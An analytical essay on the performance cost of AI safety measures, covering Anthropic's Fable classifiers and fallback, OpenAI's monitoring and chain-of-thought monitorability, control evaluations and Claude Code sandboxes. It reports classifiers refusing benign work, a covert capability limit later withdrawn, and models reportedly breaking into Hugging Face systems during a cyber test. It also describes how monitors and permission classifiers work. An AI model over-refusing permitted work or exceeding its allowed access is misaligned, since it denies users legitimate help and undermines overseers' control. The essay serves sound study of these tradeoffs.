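In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and as Claude Fable 5 to everyone else. The two have identical weights, but Fable has additional classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the development of frontier AI models, as well as attempts to train a copycat model on its answers. Because both have had the same refusal training, any difference between their scores should come from these classifiers or from chance.

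The effect of a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. In the apps, Anthropic explains, the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on automatic fallback. A false positive can therefore mean a slightly worse answer in the apps, but no answer through the API if fallback is off.

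### Paired scores

Anthropic published separate scores for the two configurations on only a few tests. $T$ is the safety tax, here the share of Mythos's score that Fable loses:

| Test | Work | Mythos | Fable | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing real software | 80.3 | 80 | 0.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0% |
| Toolathlon | Tasks across several applications | 61.7 | 61.7 | 0% |
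| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding from a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 4.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | Science and engineering from a command line | 60.9 | 55.8 | 8.4% |

Computers can grade all of this work, so the table shows only how much the classifiers reduce performance on checkable tasks. They cause almost no reduction on ordinary software repair and office work.

The two zero differences may not be real measurements. Separate runs of a noisy test rarely match to the decimal place, and here the scores match on two tests. Anthropic may have run each test once and listed the score under both names, which would be reasonable if no classifier fired. OSWorld-Verified also couldn't have shown a large loss. R&D World (2026) lists the weaker model, Opus 4.8, at 83.4, so Fable would have lost only 1.6 points even if every task had fallen back to it.

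### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times. In 93 of Fable's 445 trials (20.9%), a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

Let $q$ be the share of trials that fall back, $s$ the success rate that Mythos would have on those trials, and $w$ the success rate with fallback. The loss is then

$$q\,(s-w)$$

If the flagged trials were typical, we could estimate the loss from the overall scores, 88.0 for Mythos and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. Fable would have lost $0.209\times5.3=1.1$ points and scored 86.9. It actually scored 84.3, a loss of 3.7 points.

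Chance could explain the whole discrepancy. If we treat the trials as independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the loss then runs from −0.8 to 8.2 points, which includes both 1.1 and zero. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both configurations did the same 89 tasks, but calculating it would require the results for each task.

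If the additional loss is real, the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8. A loss of 3.7 points is 16 or 17 additional failures in 445 trials. If all of these came from the 93 flagged trials, the success rate there was about 18 points lower than Mythos's would have been. Opus 4.8 failed about 24 more trials than Mythos over the whole test, so roughly 70% of that shortfall would have to come from the flagged trials, which were about a fifth of the total. This is plausible, since the blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5's classifier sends "the hardest tasks" to Opus 4.8.

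Switching models in the middle of a task could also make the results worse. Opus 4.8 inherits the files, the half-written code and whatever plan the stronger model was following. That helps if the plan is good and easy to pick up, but otherwise it may be worse than starting afresh. Because Opus 4.8 keeps the task until the end, one flag on a harmless command also removes the stronger model from every later step. Anthropic could measure the effect of the handover by having Opus 4.8 attempt the flagged tasks from the beginning.

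Outside testing also found a lower success rate after a fallback. The testing company Vals AI ran the next version of Fable on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 runs involved a fallback. The published scores imply that 16 of those 23 runs succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%). We can't tell from these figures whether the flagged tasks were harder or the fallback lowered the success rate.

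*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with verifiable results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% overall, so it must have done at least as well on the tasks that Fable's classifiers flagged. This hints that the weaker model or the handover, rather than harder tasks, caused most of the drop. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, though. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, Fable's combined pass rate would be 21.0%, but the testers reported 22.0%.

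On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the gap is about twice its standard error. Opus 5 scored 52.3, which is 8.6 points below Mythos 5.1 and 3.5 points below Fable 5.1. If flagged trials fell back to Opus 5 and were typical of all trials, 59% of trials would have had to fall back to produce the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

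According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics chips. Some of the biology tasks could presumably trigger the biology classifier as well.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the versions released in November 2026 as also sharing one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Those two differ in both model and safeguards, so the comparison can't show how much the safeguards reduce performance.

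### Refusal, fallback and subject matter

Without access to Mythos 5 as a baseline, testers outside Anthropic scored Fable in two ways, either accepting the fallback model's answers or counting every flagged task as a failure. The table gives Vals AI's results in percent. The last column is the share of the score that depended on fallback:

| Test | Fable version | With fallback | Flagged tasks count as failures | Share lost |
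|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 93.18 | 55.56 | 40% |
| Vals Index | 5 | 75.14 | 74.92 | 0.3% |
| Vals Index | 5.1 | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 7.0% |
| Legal Research Bench | 5.1 | 55.29 | 54.33 | 1.7% |
| SRE Bench | 5.1 | 22.90 | 10.69 | 53% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The drop of nearly 38 points means Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least that share of them after Fable 5 refused. The Vals Index combines several tests of economically useful work, and few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the many refusals mainly to questions about biology and cybersecurity. Besides GPQA and Terminal-Bench, fallback mostly affected two broad academic exams.

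Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test. On the same questions, the same classifiers lowered the score by about one percentage point with fallback and by nearly 39 points without it. The one-point loss is approximate because the scores come from different testers. The fallback model answered these questions well enough to make up for almost everything the classifiers blocked.

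SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fallback occurred on 195 of its 262 tasks, and the scores imply that 32 of those succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the other 67 (42%). Fallback recovered much less here than on GPQA, though the flagged tasks may also have been harder.

In these results, subject matter has a much larger effect than checkability. A computer can grade a GPQA answer by comparing one letter with the key. Legal research usually takes an expert to judge, yet refusals reduce its score by only 1.7%. Using GPQA to represent checkable work and legal research to represent hard-to-verify work would give an asymmetry of about −39 percentage points, nearly all of it because GPQA contains biology and chemistry.

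The most complete block was also on checkable work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation, and more than 248,000 automated tests grade the results. Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block this kind of reconstruction. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the tests, depending on how many sessions it had for each program, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. A user whose blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose about 5 percentage points, and a user without fallback would be unable to do the task.

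Fallback is probably less common in ordinary use than in benchmark testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, while Anthropic says it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Some biology results do suggest a greater loss on tasks that require judgment. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, found that Fable 5.1 did not refuse genomic tasks that required no interpretation, such as counting the genetic differences between a sample and a reference. Such counts are easy to verify, unlike many interpretations. But the classifiers may treat interpretation as more dangerous, since someone planning a harmful experiment needs to know what the differences do. LatchBio could separate these explanations by comparing interpretation tasks that have known answers with equally sensitive ones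 whose answers experts dispute.

The software used to run the model also affected how often it refused. On one of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 had usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Changing the software can therefore nearly triple the refusal rate on the same biology tasks, without changing how easy the answers are to check.

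### Open-ended work has few pairs

Scores for both Mythos and Fable on the same research reports and professional documents would be more useful, but Anthropic ran most of its tests on only one of the two configurations. On DRACO, the test of research reports graded with rubrics, it scored only Mythos 5, at 86.4%. Artificial Analysis tested only Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, the blind comparison of professional work, and gave it a rating of 1932 with fallback switched on. For version 5.1, Anthropic's summary table gives Fable and Mythos one shared rating on each of GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase.

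If the classifiers rarely fire on this work, the missing scores would differ very little. A report on a company's pricing would seldom trigger them, and when $q$ is near zero, so is the loss, $q(s-w)$, however hard the report is to judge. If the classifiers do fire, the loss depends on how much better the stronger model is at that task. On a report about vaccine manufacturing, both $q$ and $s-w$ could be large.

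Users' impressions suggest that the difference between the models grows with difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. If so, falling back would make little difference on an everyday question but could set the work back a lot during a week-long project. But difficult work can still be checkable, and a long software migration with good tests would also suffer.

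Open-ended work can get the full benefit of the stronger model if its subject is harmless. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written soon after the June release, reported that nearly all of Fable 5's comments on a draft were "spot on" and that it could help in ways earlier models couldn't. Criticism of an essay is among the hardest tasks to grade automatically. This evidence is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, and he couldn't compare the comments with what Mythos would have written.

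Some tests never took place because of another restriction, Anthropic's requirement that every Fable 5 user let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a test of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions under those terms. A model can't have memorised private questions, so without them it is harder to measure how much the other safeguards reduce performance.

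### The hidden limits on AI development

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, one safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models. Instead of using a visible fallback, Anthropic limited Fable's performance on these requests and didn't tell the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

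As with the refusals of protein-design requests, a small average can hide a large effect on some organisations. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the affected 0.03% of traffic would be 30% of theirs. If they were large AI companies that produced 3% of all traffic, it would be 1% of theirs. The estimate also counts all affected requests together, so it doesn't show how many were legitimate.

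Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build powerful and risky AI systems faster, without adequate safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but this rule does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. The safeguard was supposed to be narrow, covering work such as pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training on many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

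Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and thought the justification about AI systems improving themselves sounded rather like science fiction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

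Anthropic backed down within two days. By June 11, it had revised its description of the safeguard, which now sends flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. In an update, Interconnects' critical newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

The secrecy would have mattered most for answers that people can't check. Suppose a hidden limit reduces the model's success rate from 80% to 60%. Out of 40 script repairs, the number that pass their tests falls from about 32 to 24, and a researcher who remembers how the model used to perform will probably suspect something. Suppose the same researcher also asks the model to choose among project outlines 40 times, and can tell a good choice from a bad one 70% of the time. The number of choices that look good to the researcher falls from about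 25 to 22. Chance often produces a difference of that size, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect a limit.

A notice of fallback is therefore more useful on hard-to-verify work, where it may be the researcher's only reason to ask another model or a colleague. But the researcher can't tell from the notice whether the answer is worse, or by how much.

Much of the work that the hidden limits targeted can be only partly tested. An engineer can tell when a training pipeline crashes and can measure how fast it runs. But if it runs 10% slower than the one an unrestricted model would have designed, the engineer has nothing to compare it with and may accept it as a good result. For the same reason, alignment researchers could hardly have documented a false positive under the original design. They use many of the same tools as other AI developers, so a legitimate question about training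 could have triggered the limits, and the poor answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

After Anthropic switched to visible fallback, Fable still did well at AI research that a computer can score. Fable 5.1 came first on Vals AI's RSI Index, which has five tasks in autonomous language-model research and development. It scored 35.03%, compared with 32.10% for Opus 5. The classifiers evidently don't block all such work, but without a score for Mythos 5.1, we can't tell how much they lowered Fable's score.

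People can also misread a disclosed fallback. Fable 5 was off the market for part of June because of a US export ban. paddo recounts that when it returned in July, many users believed Anthropic had made the model worse. An outside tester found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing tasks to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry but did not mark it in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

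### Retuning the classifiers

How much a classifier hinders a model's work changes whenever the developer adjusts the classifier. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that could produce false positives, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026). Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the reduction in biology-related fallbacks at about 85% across Anthropic's products.

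Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it thought delaying the whole model by weeks or months to refine the classifier would be worse. To improve the classifier, the company rewrote the rules that distinguish permitted from restricted requests, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier on them.

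The 85% reduction is in all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it isn't the reduction in false positives. For example, if 90 of every 100 fallbacks were false positives before the update and the new classifier still catches the other 10, then 5 of the 15 remaining fallbacks are false positives. That is a 94% reduction in false positives. Anthropic doesn't give the actual proportions, which would also depend on what people ask.

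The update mostly helped doctors, nurses, and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore probably widened the gap between everyday use and both kinds of research, because the restricted subjects include checkable tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure, and hard-to-verify ones, such as choosing a drug target.

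The remaining loss could be large. Anthropic says its own protein designers did some parts of drug design about ten times as fast with Mythos 5. Finding out how much of that speed a Fable user loses would require a comparison with Opus 5 on the same work. Anthropic has since opened a programme that lets verified life scientists use Mythos with fewer restrictions, so the loss now falls mainly on researchers who can't or don't join.

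Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers also produced fewer false positives at launch than Fable 5's did. It says they still fire more readily than those on Opus 5, because it kept a wider safety margin for the new model, which is better at cyberattacks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results are consistent with a drop in false positives. Anthropic saw fallback in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials in June, and Vals AI saw it in 8.6% of Fable 5.1's runs in September, though they may have used different set-ups.

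How much performance users lose to the classifiers also depends on what would have happened without them. Fable 5 scored 4.2% lower than Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, users would have had Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7, and Fable 5's 84.3 is about 2% higher than that. A user deciding whether to pay for Fable needs the comparison with Opus, but we need the one with Mythos to study the effect of the restriction itself.

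To test this, researchers could give the model the same biology tasks before and after an update like the one in August, some with known answers and some that experts have to judge, and see which kind improves more. They would have to save the earlier results, because outsiders can't go back to the old classifier. They would also have to keep the fallback model the same. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August, so an improvement between those dates could come from a better fallback model, fewer false positives, or both.

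## Monitoring and human review

A monitor lets the model work and watches for signs of misbehaviour, so it can add expense and delay without lowering test scores. The developer pays for computing, monitoring sometimes slows the work, and people spend time reviewing what is flagged. The developer may also give up some performance to keep the model's reasoning readable.

### Computing, delay and people's time

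*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August for its riskiest work. The 20% applies only to the work the system covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it. Users lose nothing if there is spare computing capacity, but with a fixed compute budget, a 20% overhead means 17% fewer runs.

The 20% also doesn't include time lost elsewhere. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened and tested its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

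The burden of monitoring doesn't depend much on how easily the work can be checked. A monitor has about as much to read in a 500-step research project as in a 500-step coding run. Waiting three seconds for approval at each step adds 25 minutes to either one, but there is no delay if the monitor reads the record while the agent keeps working.

The section headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. How much human time these layers save depends on how many cases get through. If one run in 1,000 reaches a person who needs half an hour to deal with it, human review takes an average of 1.8 seconds per run. If one run in 20 does, the average is 90 seconds.

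Some suspicions could take much longer than that half hour to review. If the monitor flags an agent for possibly opening a password file, a reviewer can check the log, regardless of whether the agent was repairing a script or choosing among research outlines. If the monitor flags it for possibly recommending a bad outline on purpose, the reviewer has to know which outline was good, and even then may be unable to tell sabotage from poor judgment. So hard-to-verify work probably takes more human time per flag when the suspicion concerns the content of the work, but not when it concerns what the agent did on the computer.

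Monitoring can also improve the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) lists ordinary mistakes, along with unauthorised actions, among the things monitoring can detect. Warning about a mistake in a script may add little, because the tests would have caught it anyway, but warning that a research recommendation rests on a misread paper could save months, if the monitor is good enough to detect the error. A good monitor could therefore offset some of the burden it places on hard-to-verify work.

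### The price of readable reasoning

Monitors often read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In nearly every setting that OpenAI studied, this worked substantially better than reading only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer might give up to keep this advantage.

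OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This is probably because a large model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads text can't see it.

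The monitorability score, G-mean², multiplies two success rates:

$$G^2=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

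The tax has two parts. The smaller model needs more computing for its longer reasoning, and it ends up slightly less capable than the large model would be with the same additional computing. OpenAI calls the loss of capability small but gives no single figure for it. If the large model would solve 70% of a set of problems and the small one solves 68%, the safety tax on the score is about 3%, not counting any additional computing. OpenAI also didn't consider how much longer the user has to wait.

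GPQA-Diamond's science questions, AIME 2025's competition mathematics and CodeForces' programming problems, the three capability tests behind this comparison, are all checkable, so they can't show whether the tradeoff is worse on hard-to-verify work. There is some reason to expect that it is, because the models had practised reasoning on these kinds of checkable problem. It is much less clear whether a small model can make up for its size by thinking longer about three research outlines. OpenAI warns that the tradeoff may change on less familiar tasks. It also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend.

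On the other hand, readable reasoning may be more useful to the user when the answer is hard to verify. A researcher who can see that the model rejected an outline because of an outdated result can correct the mistake, while a programmer whose code passes forty tests has less need for the explanation. Users get this benefit only if the developer shows them the reasoning and the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

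The performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable probably varies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. In one small model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced performance. In another, more capable versions were less monitorable on mathematics but more monitorable on code. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit training objective, which might reduce the loss if the training does little damage elsewhere.

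Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring models through their reasoning will get harder as they become more intelligent. Better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones. If this continues, a developer who insists on readable reasoning will have to give up more of the newest models' abilities, and will lose the most on the work where those models have improved most.

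### When AI help saves time

People also review AI work simply to find out whether it is any good. Suppose a person needs $H$ hours to do a task alone, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. Using the AI takes $g$ hours of the person's time and checking the result takes $v$. If the result is bad, the person starts again and does the whole task. The expected time is then $g+v+(1-p)H$, which is less than $H$ only if

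$$g+v<pH$$

Take a four-hour task with $p=0.6$, so that $pH$ is 2.4 hours, and suppose using the AI takes 12 minutes. A quick test takes another 6 minutes, while an expert review takes three hours:

| | Quick test | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Using and checking the AI ($g+v$) | 0.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Expected time redoing failures | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Total | 1.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
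| Compared with working alone | saves 2.1 hours | loses 0.8 hours |

The AI is equally good at both tasks, yet it halves the time for one and makes the other take longer. With the three-hour review, it would save time only if its success rate were above 80%. The example assumes that the check is always right and that a failed attempt is worthless. If reviewing a failure taught the expert enough to do the task in three hours instead of four, the total would fall to 4.4 hours, which is still longer than the four hours the expert would need without the AI.

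A researcher could easily blame safety restrictions for this. But the three hours aren't part of the safety tax, because the researcher would need them even with a completely unrestricted model. Only checking that someone adds for safety counts, such as a search for signs of sabotage. If that takes $s$ hours, and usefulness means the time that the AI saves, the safety tax is

$$T=\frac{s}{pH-g-v}$$

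up to a maximum of 100%, at which point the person is better off working alone.

In the example with the quick test, a half-hour safety check uses up 24% of the 2.1 hours saved. With the expert review and $p=0.6$, the AI saves no time even without the safety check, so there is no saving to reduce. If $p$ rises to 0.9, the AI saves 0.4 hours, and the same half-hour check eliminates that saving. The safety tax is then 100%, and the asymmetry between the two tasks is 76 percentage points.

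Slow quality checks leave only a small saving, which is easy to lose. This is a better argument for a positive asymmetry than the length of expert reviews alone. However, the expert is already reading the work closely and may need only ten more minutes to look for sabotage, whereas someone who just runs a test has to open the script specially. Ten minutes would take up 42% of the expert's saving, which would reduce the asymmetry with the half-hour script check to 18 points.

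### The time and cost of professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues used nearly the same formula to estimate how much time and money AI could save on GDPval's professional tasks. The 220 tasks took an expert an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86. In their main scenarios, the professional accepts the work if it beats a human expert's and otherwise does the task alone, after either one attempt by the model or as many as it takes. Figures above 1 mean that the model helps:

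| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts | Cost advantage, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert, but review and rework reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. On average, the model took between four and five minutes per task, review took 109 minutes, and redoing the failures took 246. The total was about 360 minutes, 44 fewer than an expert took alone.

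Repeated attempts improve the results with GPT-5 but make them even worse with GPT-4o, which follows from the break-even formula. Each additional attempt takes nearly two hours, mostly for review. With GPT-4o, each has a 12.5% chance of saving 404 minutes, so the expected saving is only about 50 minutes.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but a better model only reduces the rework. As long as every task needs a 109-minute review, even a perfect model could let the professional work at most 3.7 times as fast.

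The estimates may understate how much the models help, because work can be judged worse than an expert's and still be usable. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If a professional redid only that 29%, about 18% of all tasks would need rework, and the professional would be about 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. However, about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, and the estimates don't include the damage such mistakes would do.

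Patwardhan and colleagues didn't compare restricted and unrestricted models, so their estimates don't measure a safety tax. They also left out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which often needs review too. The estimates do show that the time saved can leave little room for further checks. A ten-minute safety check on each of GPT-5's tasks would use up 23% of the 44 minutes saved per task.

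### What scientists want to check

Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would need before trusting AI agents with their studies. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

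Several of the scientists check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors in confidently worded answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Even a correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission.

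Many of the scientists would gladly hand over data processing, coding, records of experimental procedures and administration, which would leave them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. They were more hesitant to hand over work when doing so might affect their expertise. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later, and another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which research tasks agents take on and how they do them.

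Only some of these checks would count towards the safety tax. Looking up a citation is normal scientific practice, and a careful professor would do it for a student's draft too. Recording every file that an agent opens is closer to a safety measure. If a scientist wouldn't let any AI choose a research direction, the scientist loses nothing from a restriction on that kind of work, however much it weakens the model's judgment.

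Interviews are good for discovering concerns but poor for measuring how common they are. If 15% of scientists had a particular worry, a random group of 17 would include at least one of them 94% of the time. But if nine of the 17 mentioned a worry, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 77%, and Ai2 recruited through a network from its earlier surveys rather than at random. More importantly, nobody in the interviews did the same work with and without a restriction, so the scientists could explain what they want to verify, but not how much verification reduces performance or whether it finds many errors.

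Ai2 proposes tests that would come closer to an answer. One would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, which experimenters could plant to make part of this hard-to-verify task checkable. Another would check whether a coding agent's code works and whether the agent opens files it has no permission to use.

### What control evaluations count as useful

Control evaluations seem to be the obvious place to look for the usefulness lost to safety restrictions. Redwood Research scores usefulness as if the model weren't scheming, so a false alarm that interrupts honest work lowers the usefulness score, while catching real sabotage counts towards safety.

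Most control evaluations have used programming and other computer tasks with automatic tests, so their usefulness score is essentially a success rate on checkable work. If a model passes 95% as many tests under a set of restrictions as it does without them, the safety tax on that work is 5%. This result doesn't estimate the tax on research judgment. A success rate also excludes the hours people spend on review, unless the experimenters subtract them separately.

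These evaluations are difficult to extend to hard-to-verify work because the experimenters would have to judge both its usefulness and its harm. A judge who misses the difference between a strong report and a weak one will probably also miss deliberate damage to a report. The restrictions would then seem to reduce usefulness less, and prevent more harm, than they actually do. Redwood Research values control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than they can evaluate alignment, but that advantage shrinks when experts disagree about what good work looks like.

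### Confining costly checks to a few tasks

A company that makes all its AI work expensive for the sake of safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. One reply is that only a few tasks could lead to a catastrophe, so the company can reserve the costly checks for those. If a share $f$ of tasks costs $m$ times as much as usual, and the rest cost the same as before, the total cost rises by

$$f(m-1)$$

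If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much as they otherwise would, the total cost rises by $0.01\times9=9\%$. OpenAI's new monitoring already limits the added cost by covering only some of its work. If that work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the 20% overhead would add 2% overall.

The 9% overhead depends on correctly identifying the risky tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks are risky, and a screening system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. The system then sends 5.85% of all tasks for extra checks, nearly six times as many as planned. The overhead rises from 9% to 53%, and one risky task in ten still goes unchecked.

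The new monitoring followed an incident in July in which, according to Constantin, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face during a test of their offensive cyber skills. That test was easy to recognise as risky beforehand, but a routine request that turns dangerous halfway through is much harder to identify.

The calculation also holds only if risky tasks use no more computing than ordinary ones. If they are 1% of tasks but use 20% of the computing, because they include the longest research projects, checks that multiply their computing by ten add 180% to the total. If the checks require experts rather than computers, the main limit may be a shortage of qualified people rather than money. Reviewing 1% of 100,000 tasks for three hours each takes 3,000 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

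A small average can also hide a large difference between kinds of work. Suppose a developer classes 0.5% of checkable tasks and 4% of hard-to-verify tasks as risky. If a risky task costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the overheads are 4.5% and 36%. The gap would arise because hard-to-verify work is checked more often, not because each check does more harm.

Companies can sometimes reorganise work so that less of it is risky. An agent might prepare a database update freely and face costly checks only when it asks to change the live system, just as a company lets a few employees make bank transfers and has everyone else submit requests. This is harder to do when an agent must judge whether a new model is safe to release. A mistake could come from any paper the agent read or any step in its argument, so checking only the final recommendation may not be enough.

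## Sandboxes, tool limits and permission prompts

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever the request is about and whatever the agent's intentions. It makes some jobs impossible, while permission prompts mostly slow jobs down.

### Repairing the script in a sandbox

Suppose the researcher gives the script with six failing tests to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and turns on its sandbox. By default, the agent can then read files but write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. It can still open the script, edit it and run all forty tests without asking for permission.

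Then suppose one test needs a library the computer doesn't have. All internet traffic passes through a program outside the sandbox that restricts which addresses the agent can reach. The user has to confirm any new address, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. The repair takes a minute longer if the user agrees, but it becomes impossible if the user refuses and the script can't run without the library.

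In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier handles most permission prompts in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first lets the agent read and search files freely, the second lets it edit files inside the project, and the third sends everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to the classifier. The default rules let the agent install packages that the project already lists, but not run code copied from someone else's project. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the run instead.

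The second job, choosing among three outlines, needs no approvals if the relevant papers are already in the folder. If the agent has to search the web, it needs approval for each new site.

A benchmark can miss much of the loss if it counts only the jobs that become impossible. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that the sandbox makes impossible and $d$ the proportional increase in the time that each task takes. If the agent spends as long on the impossible tasks as on the others, the safety tax on the work it finishes in a fixed period is

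$$T=1-\frac{1-u}{1+d}$$

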